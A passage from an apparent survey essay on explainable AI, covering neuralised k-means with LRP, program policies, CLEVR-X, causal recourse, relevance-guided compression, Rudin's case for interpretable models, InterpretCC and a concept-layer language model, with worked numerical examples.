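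Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), whose group included Montavon, Samek and Müller, solved this in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* by rewriting the clustering model as a neural network. They called this step neuralisation. If $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$ and $\mu_k$ is the centre of a competing cluster, the network computes

$$f_c(x) = \min_{k \neq c}\bigl[\,2(\mu_c - \mu_k)\cdot x + \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2\,\bigr]$$

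The expression in brackets is the squared distance from $x$ to the competing centre minus the squared distance to $\mu_c$. The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a linear function that a single neuron can compute. The minimum then selects the closest competitor. The result is positive exactly when $\mu_c$ is the nearest centre, so the network assigns every point to the same cluster as k-means. The network needs no training because all its weights come from the centres.

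Suppose that there are two centres, $\mu_c = (0,0)$ and $\mu_k = (4,0)$, and that the point is $x = (1,3)$. The formula gives

$$f_c(x) = 2(-4, 0)\cdot(1,3) + 16 - 0 = -8 + 16 = 8$$

The point therefore belongs to cluster $c$. Its squared distances to the two centres are 10 and 18, which also differ by 8. The second coordinate does not affect the choice of cluster, even though the point is three units from its own centre along that coordinate and only one unit along the first. Both centres have a second coordinate of zero, so the three units add 9 to both squared distances.

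To divide the 8 between the features, Kauffmann and colleagues use a version of LRP. For each competitor it measures the features from the midpoint between the two centres, $m_k = (\mu_c + \mu_k)/2$:

$$R_i = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{(x_i - m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{\sum_j (x_j - m_{jk})\,w_{jk}}\,R_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)$$

Here the midpoint is $(2,0)$ and the weights are $(-8, 0)$. The first feature gets a score of $(1-2)\times(-8) = 8$ and the second gets 0. Kauffmann and colleagues proved that with two clusters these scores are the Shapley values relative to the midpoint. The midpoint is a sensible reference for explaining why the point is in one cluster and not the other, because it is equally close to both centres.

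With more than two clusters, the method must also divide the score between the competitors. Competitor $k$ receives a share $R_k$ proportional to $\exp(-\beta h_k)$, where $h_k$ is the expression in brackets for that competitor. Close competitors therefore get more than distant ones. If we add a third centre at $(0,8)$, the values of $h_k$ are 8 and 16, so $f_c$ is still 8. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to one divided by the average of $f_c$ over the data. If that average is 8, about 5.8 of the score goes to the centre at $(4,0)$ and 2.2 to the one at $(0,8)$. The feature scores are then 5.8 and 2.2, because the second coordinate keeps the point out of the third cluster.

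Kauffmann and colleagues tried the approach on messages from 20 newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, scoring 32% on the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between two groupings. The same type of model scored 45% when they fixed the assignments to the true newsgroups. A developer might have rejected the clustering because of its low score. The explanations showed that two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster because of words such as "version", "DOS" and "windows". Another pair shared physics terms such as "Einstein" and "atoms". Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that the clusters were meaningful even where they did not follow the newsgroups. However, they picked these few messages themselves, so the examples show what a developer could learn from such explanations, not how good the clustering was overall.

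The same rewriting works for more flexible models. Kernel k-means can find clusters with curved boundaries, and Kauffmann and colleagues rewrote a version of it as a four-layer network. The number of neurons grows with the square of the number of points that represent each cluster, so they recommend about ten points per cluster. When k-means runs on the output of a deep network, the new layers go on top of the network's existing layers, and LRP continues down to the pixels.

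Other clustering methods, such as DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering, have no such exact equivalent. For these, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting a kernel k-means model to the finished clusters and explaining that model instead. They argue that this model is less likely than a generic classifier to reach the same clusters by a different strategy, because it needs less adjustment to fit them.

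### Policies in the form of programs

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It ends up with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the system may encounter. When the policy is a deep network, people have to make sense of a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. The book's chapter on program synthesis avoids this problem by replacing the network with a short program.

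One example is a car that has to leave a parking space between two stationary cars. The program has three driving modes:

1. Drive forwards and to the left until the car in front is close.
2. Reverse to the right until the car behind is close, then return to the first mode, unless there is now room to leave.
3. Drive forwards and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

Programs like this are hard to learn directly. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, but a small change to an if-then rule often has either no effect or a very large one. The usual solution is to train a network first and then search for a program that imitates it.

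Copying the network's recorded actions does not work well. If the network always drives in the centre of the lane, the record contains no examples of how to return there. A program that drifts slightly to one side is then in an unfamiliar situation and may drift further. An algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the program drive, collecting the states it reaches, and fitting a new program to what the network would do in those states, then repeating the process several times.

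A further refinement takes into account that some mistakes cost more than others. In the video game Pong, the direction in which the paddle moves is crucial when the ball is about to leave the screen and almost irrelevant when the ball is far away. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network's policy after that. If the network would choose $a$ and the program would choose $\hat a$, the program's mistake costs

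$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\hat a)$$

The search gives more weight to states where a bad choice could greatly worsen the outcome. This produces much smaller programs than DAgger does, because the programs don't have to copy the network's unimportant choices.

Because the parking program is readable, a human expert could make the car get out of the space faster by changing a few numbers, so that it steered as sharply as possible and drove closer to its neighbours. Nobody could edit the weights of a network in that way. Researchers could also check the program with dReach, software that proves properties of systems with both continuous motion and separate modes. The program was safe under small disturbances for up to seven changes of mode, but under larger disturbances dReach found a case in which the car hit the one in front. The researchers fixed this by making the car change direction at a greater distance,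 the opposite of what the expert had done to save time.

The program also did better than the neural network in spaces that required more back-and-forth movements than the ones in training, where the network had several collisions. This is probably because the program can only repeat a simple manoeuvre, which happens to be the right solution, whereas the network could learn something that worked only on the training tasks.

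These are small problems with few variables, and finding a good program still takes a lot of computation. Within those limits, the approach has an advantage over any heatmap when the program itself controls the car, because reading the program reveals the actual rule and the teacher network is no longer involved. If the network stays in control, the program only approximates it and has the same weakness as LIME's linear model.

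### Explanations in words with known answers

The book includes work on explanations written as sentences, which fits the workshop's second theme, explanations beyond heatmaps. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) studies visual question answering, where a model receives an image and a question about it. People wrote the explanations in earlier collections for this task, and the quality varied. One justified the claim that a woman was holding a child by stating that if a woman holds a child, she is holding a child. Another relied on knowing what cars looked like in the 1950s. A model's explanation may differ from a human-written one like these and still be better.

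CLEVR-X avoids this by generating explanations for the artificial images in CLEVR, an older dataset. Each image contains three to ten simple objects of known size, colour, material and shape. A file called a scene graph records these properties and the objects' relative positions. Every question comes with a small program that finds the answer from the scene graph.

One question asks how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball. The program finds the ball, collects everything to its right, keeps the cyan objects and counts them. Salewski and colleagues recorded the objects the program found along the way, removed properties irrelevant to the question, and inserted the rest into a sentence template. The answer is 1, and the explanation is that there is a cyan cylinder on the right side of the purple metallic ball. By varying the templates and synonyms, they produced up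 to ten explanations for each question.

The dataset has 3.6 million explanations for about 850,000 image-question pairs, compared with fewer than 42,000 in VQA-X, a human-written collection. Salewski and colleagues set aside 644,151 of the explanations, covering 15,000 images, as a test set. The type of every question is known, so researchers can check separately how well a model explains counting, comparisons or chains of spatial relations.

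Salewski and colleagues call an explanation complete if someone could answer the question about the image from the explanation alone. In a user study, they confirmed that their explanations were complete and contained relevant information.

CLEVR-X cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The correct explanation follows the program that generated the answer, but a neural network may arrive at the same answer in another way. The models that Salewski and colleagues tested learn to produce an answer and a sentence together, so a network could guess that the number is 1 and still write a correct sentence about the cylinder. Models are known to have answered questions in common datasets from patterns in the wording, without using the image. A high score therefore shows that a model can describe the evidence for an answer, which is useful to a reader,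 but not that it used that evidence.

### Recourse and the effects of an action

A person who has been refused a loan usually cares less about the model than about how to get a different decision. Researchers call getting that different decision recourse. A counterfactual explanation seems useful for recourse because it describes a similar applicant who would have succeeded, but it treats the features as if a person could change them one at a time.

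A hypothetical lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to three times the number of years in their present job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns 42,000 and has been in the job for five years gets $42 + 15 = 57$ points. The applicant could reach 60 with an income of 45,000, which is 7% higher, or with a sixth year in the job, which is 20% more. A program that looks for the smallest percentage change will recommend the higher income.

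Now suppose the applicant's employer pays fixed salaries, so earning more means changing jobs. The applicant finds a new job that pays 46,000 and applies again. Changing jobs resets the years in the present job to zero, and the total falls to 46 points. Waiting a year would have given $42 + 18 = 60$ points, enough for the loan. The counterfactual correctly described an input the model would accept, but acting on it was the wrong choice.

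Side effects can also reduce the change an applicant needs to make. Suppose a lender adds income to twice the applicant's savings, counting each 1,000 as one point, and someone is six points short. A counterfactual may give 6,000 more in income as the change needed. But if the applicant saves a quarter of any extra income, each additional 1,000 earned adds 1.5 points, so 4,000 is enough.

Karimi and colleagues, who presented a poster on the subject at the workshop, contributed a chapter on causal recourse to the ICML volume. The usual counterfactual method searches for the cheapest changed input $x'$ that a model $h$ accepts. Causal recourse searches for the cheapest action $a$:

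$$\min_{x'}\ \text{cost}(x, x') \ \text{ with } h(x') = 1 \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a) \ \text{ with } h(x_a) = 1$$

where $x_a$ describes the person after the action and all its consequences. To calculate $x_a$, one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes, plus a term for everything else about the individual. The person's present features determine this extra term. The calculation keeps it fixed, makes the change and works out the features that depend on it.

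Lenders rarely know these equations. Karimi and colleagues showed that without them, nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will succeed. Even if a lender knows that income affects savings, the size of the effect may differ from one applicant to another. They proposed two probabilistic methods. The first uses many plausible sets of equations to find an action that will probably work for the individual applicant. The second requires weaker assumptions and estimates how well an action works on average for similar people.

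They tested these methods on artificial causal models with three variables and a partly artificial model of loan approval with seven. Such tests can show that a method handles uncertainty properly if its causal assumptions are right, but finding reasonable assumptions for real applicants is harder and remains to be done. The lender in the example would have to know that its applicant can earn more only by changing jobs.

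### Relevance scores that nobody reads

The workshop's third theme was using explanations to improve models. Some contributors to the book used attributions to find and correct models that rely on misleading cues. Explanations can also guide compression, which helps large networks fit on phones and other small devices with limited memory. Becking, Dreyer and Samek developed a method, *ECQx* (2021), that uses relevance scores to decide which parts of a network to remove.

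One way to shrink a network is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. The file then needs to store only a short code for each weight. If many weights become zero, an efficient code makes the file smaller still. The method that Becking and colleagues built on chooses the permitted value $c$ for a weight $w$ that minimises

$$(w - c)^2 - \lambda \log_2 P_c$$

The first term is the rounding error. $P_c$ is the share of weights that have the value $c$, so $-\log_2 P_c$ is roughly the number of bits needed to store each one. $\lambda$ determines how much file size counts compared with accuracy. Zero is normally the most common value, so it takes the fewest bits to store.

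This formula favours large weights, but a small weight may be important if it carries a strong signal. Becking and colleagues use LRP to calculate how much relevance passes through each weight and multiply the penalty for rounding it to zero by a factor that increases with that relevance. For example, if half of the weights are zero, a quarter are 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for rounding a weight of 0.3 is $0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19$ for zero and $0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24$ for 0.5, so the weight becomes zero. If the weight is highly relevant and the factor is 1.5, the penalty for zero rises to 0.285 and the weight becomes 0.5. A weight of 0.4 would normally become 0.5, with a penalty of 0.21 compared with 0.26 for zero. If its relevance is low and the factor is 0.5, the penalty for zero falls to 0.13 and the weight becomes zero.

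Becking and colleagues tested ECQx on spoken commands and on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Pascal VOC. The compressed networks used two to five bits per weight, performed as well as the originals or better, and had files up to 103 times smaller. Cutting the usual 32 bits to two would make a file only 16 times smaller, so the largest reductions also depend on the many zero weights and the efficient encoding.

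In this application, nobody has to look at the relevance scores. If LRP assigned them badly, the compressed network would measurably lose accuracy. Good results show that the scores are useful for choosing weights, but not that a person who sees them as a heatmap will draw correct conclusions.

### What became of the proposals

*Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) continued the work on clustering. It used neuralised k-means and LRP to find out which industries characterise different states of the US stock market. The method needed a separate network for each cluster, since each network only determines whether a point belongs to its own cluster.

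By 2024, members of the original group had turned to large models that learn from unlabelled data and serve as the basis for many other systems. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used explanation methods designed for such models and found that many of the models were right for the wrong reasons. A Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner, occurs when a model scores well by using a cue that merely correlates with the right answer. Such a fault in a widely used base model can affect every system built on it, so the early decision to look beyond classifiers seems well judged.

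Other researchers have used relevance scores for compression. *Mix-QViT*, a method for vision transformers, uses LRP to estimate how much each layer contributes to the final classification. It also tests each layer directly by reducing the precision of that layer alone and measuring the effect on performance. Important or sensitive layers then get more bits. The direct test is a sensible addition because it does not depend on LRP being right.

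Large language models have made explanations in words far more common than the organisers could have expected, because people can now ask any chatbot to justify its answer. Datasets like CLEVR-X contributed little to this change, but the gap in CLEVR-X now matters more, because a chatbot can write a convincing justification unrelated to how it reached the answer.

Program policies and causal recourse have had less practical influence. Neural networks are still the usual choice for complicated control tasks, where searching for a program takes too much computation and there is no exact model of the environment to verify it against. Causal recourse requires knowledge about applicants that lenders mostly lack, and a lender that gives causal advice takes on some responsibility if the advice fails.

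The field as a whole changed less than the organisers had hoped. Paterakis and colleagues reported that, three years after the book came out, most explanation methods still focused on model outputs.

### The objection that the agenda rests on disputed attributions

If attributions can mislead people about image classifiers, extending them to clustering may only spread the problem. This objection applies to the work on clustering and, to a lesser extent, compression, both of which use LRP. Program policies, CLEVR-X and causal recourse are unaffected because they do not need feature attributions.

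Samek, Müller and others had already defended LRP against the randomisation tests. For clustering, Kauffmann and colleagues offer a partial answer. Earlier researchers had explained k-means by training a decision tree to imitate it, usually sacrificing some faithfulness to make the tree readable. The neuralised model gives the same assignments as k-means for every possible point, so the conversion loses no faithfulness.

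This settles whether the scores explain the right model, but not whether they are the right explanation of it. In the example with two clusters, LRP gives the first feature a score of 8, while gradient-times-input gives it $1 \times (-8) = -8$. Gradient-times-input measures from $(0,0)$, the centre of the cluster being explained, and moving away from that centre weakens the case for membership. LRP measures from the midpoint between the clusters, so it counts the same position as evidence for membership. Kauffmann and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the midpoint, since their scores stay the same when all the data is shifted by a fixed amount, while those of gradient-times-input do not. But a reader who sees only a positive score still needs to know which reference point it was measured from.

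With a third cluster, the scores also depend on the choice of $\beta$, which sets how much more near competitors count than distant ones. The two features in the example get 4 and 4 if $\beta$ is zero and all competitors count equally, 5.8 and 2.2 at the recommended value, and 8 and 0 if $\beta$ is very large and only the nearest competitor counts. All three pairs add up to 8 and describe the same point in the same clustering. Kauffmann and colleagues proved that counting all competitors equally corresponds to a Shapley value, but they recommend the intermediate setting because it ignores distant clusters without making the scores jump when another cluster becomes the nearest.

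For plain k-means, these choices are at least visible, and a user with two clusters can check the scores by hand. But when the clustering is done on top of a deep network, LRP has to pass the scores down through all the layers, and its results depend on the same disputed rules as they do for an image classifier.

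## The case for models that are interpretable by design

People argue about how to divide a model's output between features only because they cannot see how the model produced it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and others whose decisions can seriously harm people should use models they can read directly. Later researchers have tried to make neural networks, including language models, readable in the same way.

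### Why a simpler explanation is sometimes wrong

Rudin starts by arguing that an explanation that completely reproduced a model's calculations would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant can't tell whether their case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data. A linear model could therefore use race to approximate the scores of a tool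 that uses only age and criminal history.

This argument works best against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. An exact Shapley value accurately describes the model's outputs, so it isn't "wrong". Rudin objects that heatmaps leave too much out. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical, because they show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. She would call many explanations "summaries of predictions" instead. A summary may be enough for a developer with one hypothesis to test, but a prisoner refused parole has good reason to want the whole calculation.

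### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes on most structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Many people accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate, but when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

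Her best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it by minimising

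$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute.

A short model is also less prone to clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, with 130 entries and 3% with three. A judge can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime and can allow for that. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out too.

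The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems that complex models are no more accurate than interpretable ones. Experts designed COMPAS without a machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows only that secrecy did not improve accuracy. Rudin's better evidence is that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict rearrest about equally well for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

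Rudin uses these premises to suggest a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. She considers the extra work small compared with the harm from a flawed model.

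*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complicated for models that are interpretable by design. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This argument is compatible with Rudin's law, which applies only where interpretable and opaque models perform equally well. The disagreement is about how often that happens. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she accepted that one might exist.

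### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

A common explanation for the success of short rule lists is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\theta$ is the extra error the user will tolerate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Semenova and colleagues showing that these sets are large in practice and include models with very different structures. A more varied set is more likely to include a simple model.

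Noise makes this more likely. Suppose that chance events reverse a share $\rho$ of the labels. A model that departs from the true pattern in a share $e$ of cases will then have an error of

$$\rho(1 - e) + (1 - \rho)e = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$$

Without noise, a complex model with $e = 4\%$ beats a simple one with $e = 10\%$ by six percentage points. If $\rho = 30\%$, their errors rise to 31.6% and 34%, so the gap shrinks to 2.4 points, and a user who tolerates three extra points of error can choose the simple model. On a small dataset, the complex model may also learn some of the random reversals as if they were a pattern, which would reduce its lead further.

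The argument suits Rudin's examples, because whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends on many things that aren't in the data. It is less useful for classifying photographs, because whether a picture shows a lighthouse rarely depends on chance. A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists, and even if one does, someone still has to find it.

Madsen and colleagues use the same idea against post-hoc explanations. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many models with nearly the same accuracy, and another of those models may give a feature a score of the opposite sign. The same problem applies to interpretable models. The rule list shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but an equally accurate list might use other features, so the rules are poor evidence about what causes crime.

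There is also no agreed definition of "interpretable", as *No silver bullet* points out. It argues that such models need explanations too, and the rule list shows why. For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the list predicts arrest under its first rule, but his record alone would have led to the same prediction under the third. Someone who reads only the rule that applied would think that his age and sex were decisive.

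In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) treat understanding as a matter of degree that depends on the audience. They use decision trees of different sizes to show that a transparent model may still be hard to understand. Rudin agrees that the definition of interpretability has to vary with the field. For structured data, she usually asks for models with few terms, and notes that older methods may produce 200 logical conditions where five would be as accurate.

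### Concepts and prototypes inside a network

Pixels have no individual meaning, so a short rule about them would explain little. One solution is to make a network describe the image in terms people know before it gives an answer. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network estimates a list of concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and a second part predicts the answer $y$ from those concepts alone:

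$$x \longrightarrow c \longrightarrow y$$

The second part is often a weighted sum. A network for identifying robins might give "red breast" a value of 0.9 and "hooked beak" a value of 0.2, then compute a score of $4 \times 0.9 - 3 \times 0.2 = 3$. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight can change 0.2 to zero, which raises the score to 3.6. To train such a model, someone has to label the concepts as well as the answers.

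The values can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The network might give it a value of 0.9 for articles about men and 0.8 for articles about women. Both values mean that the article is about sport, but the next layer can use the difference. The weighted sum is still a numerically faithful explanation of the calculation, but the concept's name misleads the reader. One remedy is to train the second part on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use such differences.

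Prototype networks explain an answer by showing similar examples. In ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop, each prototype corresponds to a patch of a training image, such as the head of a particular species of bird. The network turns every patch of a new image into a list of numbers, measures how close each list is to each prototype, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. The explanation pairs a patch of the new image with the training patch it resembles.

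But the network measures closeness between its own lists of numbers, and patches that are close by that measure may not look alike to a person. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that deliberately crafted noise, and even slight damage from JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet produce matches that made no sense to a human viewer. The similarity determines the output, so the explanation is faithful in that respect, but a person who sees two similar heads has to guess which features made them match.

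### InterpretCC and the five needs

Swamy, Frej and Käser share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc methods but expect people to keep preferring neural networks to traditional models, so they want networks that are interpretable by design. They make this case in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025.

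"The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations" lists five needs of people who use a model's predictions to make decisions. Explanations should arrive within seconds, reflect the model accurately or state how certain they are, help people decide what to do, make sense to people outside computer science, and stay consistent across similar cases. According to the paper, post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes and can give different results with different random seeds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an exception on speed, but it needs access to the network's weights.

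Their main proposal is InterpretCC, short for interpretable conditional computation. The simpler version, feature gating, has a small network that decides for each input which features to let through. A second network sees only those features and makes the prediction. The other version, group routing, sorts the features into groups that people have defined and gives each group its own expert network:

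$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ contains the features in group $i$, $f_i$ is the expert for that group, and $G_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. During training, all groups keep some weight so that every expert can learn. After training, a threshold sets the smaller weights to zero.

Suppose a model predicts whether a student will pass an online course. It gives a weight of 0.6 to features about regular study, 0.4 to features about working ahead, and zero to the rest. If the experts for those two groups of features output scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the model's output is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. A teacher can see which two kinds of behaviour the prediction used.

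*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) compared both versions with ordinary networks on eight datasets. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, and those for the courses are balanced accuracy because most students failed.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course DSP | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Online course Geo | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
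| Online course HWTS | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| Online course VA | 74.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| News topics | 89.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment of short texts | 91.1 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| Artificial data | 86.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Feature gating used only about 10% of the 45 features in the course data, so an explanation listed four or five. Its one significant loss was on breast cancer. That dataset covers 569 patients, with a tenth set aside for testing, so the five-point gain from group routing amounts to about three patients. For each course, the table also shows the best of three ways of grouping the features. Averaged over the four courses, the three groupings scored about 75, 77 and 78, compared with about 76 for the ordinary network. These results support the claim that the method loses little accuracy on such tasks, but not that it generally improves accuracy.

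In Swamy and Montariol's models, the gate processes all the features before selecting experts, so a feature withheld from the experts can still influence the result. The group's claim that the models can justify a prediction "because and only because" an input belongs to certain categories is therefore too strong. In an extreme case, one expert might always predict a pass and another always a fail, so the prediction would depend entirely on which one the gate selected. The experts are also ordinary networks, so a teacher learns which features they received but not how they used them, which was Rudin's objection to heatmaps.

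The method meets the need for speed because the explanation comes with the prediction. Whether the explanation helps people act depends on the groups. Swamy and colleagues concede that people cannot act on the groups in the breast cancer data, which correspond to cell nuclei. The 56 teachers they surveyed rated feature gating highest overall among four interpretable designs, but the survey did not include post-hoc explanations.

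### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the idea of a concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in step by step, in any order.

To get concept labels, the team used other AI models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. They then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

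The concept layer sits just before the output. The main network summarises the context at each position as a list of numbers $h$, which the layer splits into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ adds up the contributions of known concepts, which have names. $\hat{u}$ does the same for unknown concepts, which the model discovers during training and which have no labels in the training data. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the score of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

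$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token. If the word "goal" has a score of 6, for example, the concept "football" might supply 3.5, unknown concepts 2 and the residual 0.5. Removing "football" from the sum would lower the score by exactly 3.5.

The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, so they would do so even if the concepts were useless. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues use extra training objectives to keep the residual small and make the known concepts match their labels. After instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of the contributions to a token's score. That figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an output a reader could explain in words.

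The design also improves input attributions. Ordinary language models are not trained on the kind of baseline that integrated gradients needs. Steerling-8B is trained on masked tokens throughout, so a mask is a natural baseline. The model can also retrieve training texts similar to its output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those texts caused the output.

The loss in performance from interpretable design is hard to isolate. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. After tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with about 45% for five such models. The other models' developers had used two to sixteen times as much computing power, which probably explains part of the gap.

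For a fairer comparison, the team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They concluded that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power, rather than a growing penalty. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The layer makes up 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This also makes the trend hard to extrapolate, because the smallest models have a disadvantage that disappears as they grow.

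In one test, Madsen and colleagues did find a clear trade-off. Removing the residual would force every output through the concepts, but the model performed noticeably worse without it, so they kept it. Rudin's claim that models can often be made readable without hurting performance therefore does not hold for the strictest form of this design.

### The objection from frontier models

The most capable AI systems are not interpretable by design. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks language models have made her solution outdated: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Steerling-8B does not yet refute this. Its base model scored 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

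Madsen and colleagues reply that their results make a frontier model of this kind feasible. They estimate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of such a model's parameters, and their measures of interpretability generally improved as they used more computing power. This is a reasonable argument for trying to build one, though it extrapolates far beyond the models they trained.

Leonelli proposes using a language model to read documents but not to make decisions. In an application for benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, would then determine whether the applicant qualifies. Experts would specify the diagram in advance, and an applicant could challenge a particular link in it. If the extracted facts were inconsistent, the network would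 make the language model reread the documents. However, it might not detect a wrong income that fits the other facts, and Leonelli describes the translation from language into variables as an unsolved problem. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

A transparent component also leaves the rest of a large model opaque. Madsen and colleagues promise only to answer specified questions about an output, not to account for every neuron. Rudin likewise allows for a range of models between fully transparent and lightly constrained. A partial answer is enough for some purposes. For example, a developer who finds that an unwanted concept is shaping an output can suppress it without knowing how the earlier layers work.

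But if Steerling-8B gives dangerous advice and the breakdown shows a large contribution from "chemistry", the developer still doesn't know why the network activated that concept or whether it was pursuing a further aim. Finding out would require interpreting the layers that compute $h$, which is as hard as it is in any other language model.

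## The case for studying a network's internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal features and computations that produce a network's outputs. They share Rudin's dissatisfaction with heatmaps but, unlike her, study existing opaque networks. They form a hypothesis about some part of a network, change that part while the network is running, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

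*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The mechanism involves attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Researchers call a group of components that work together in this way a circuit. This circuit works for any repeated sequence, so it explains a whole class of outputs. The explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns the retrieved token into a prediction.

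### Features and superposition

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property is represented by a direction in the space of activations (the outputs of a layer's neurons) instead of by its own neuron. In this field, "feature" usually means such a direction, not an input such as a pixel.

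Two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

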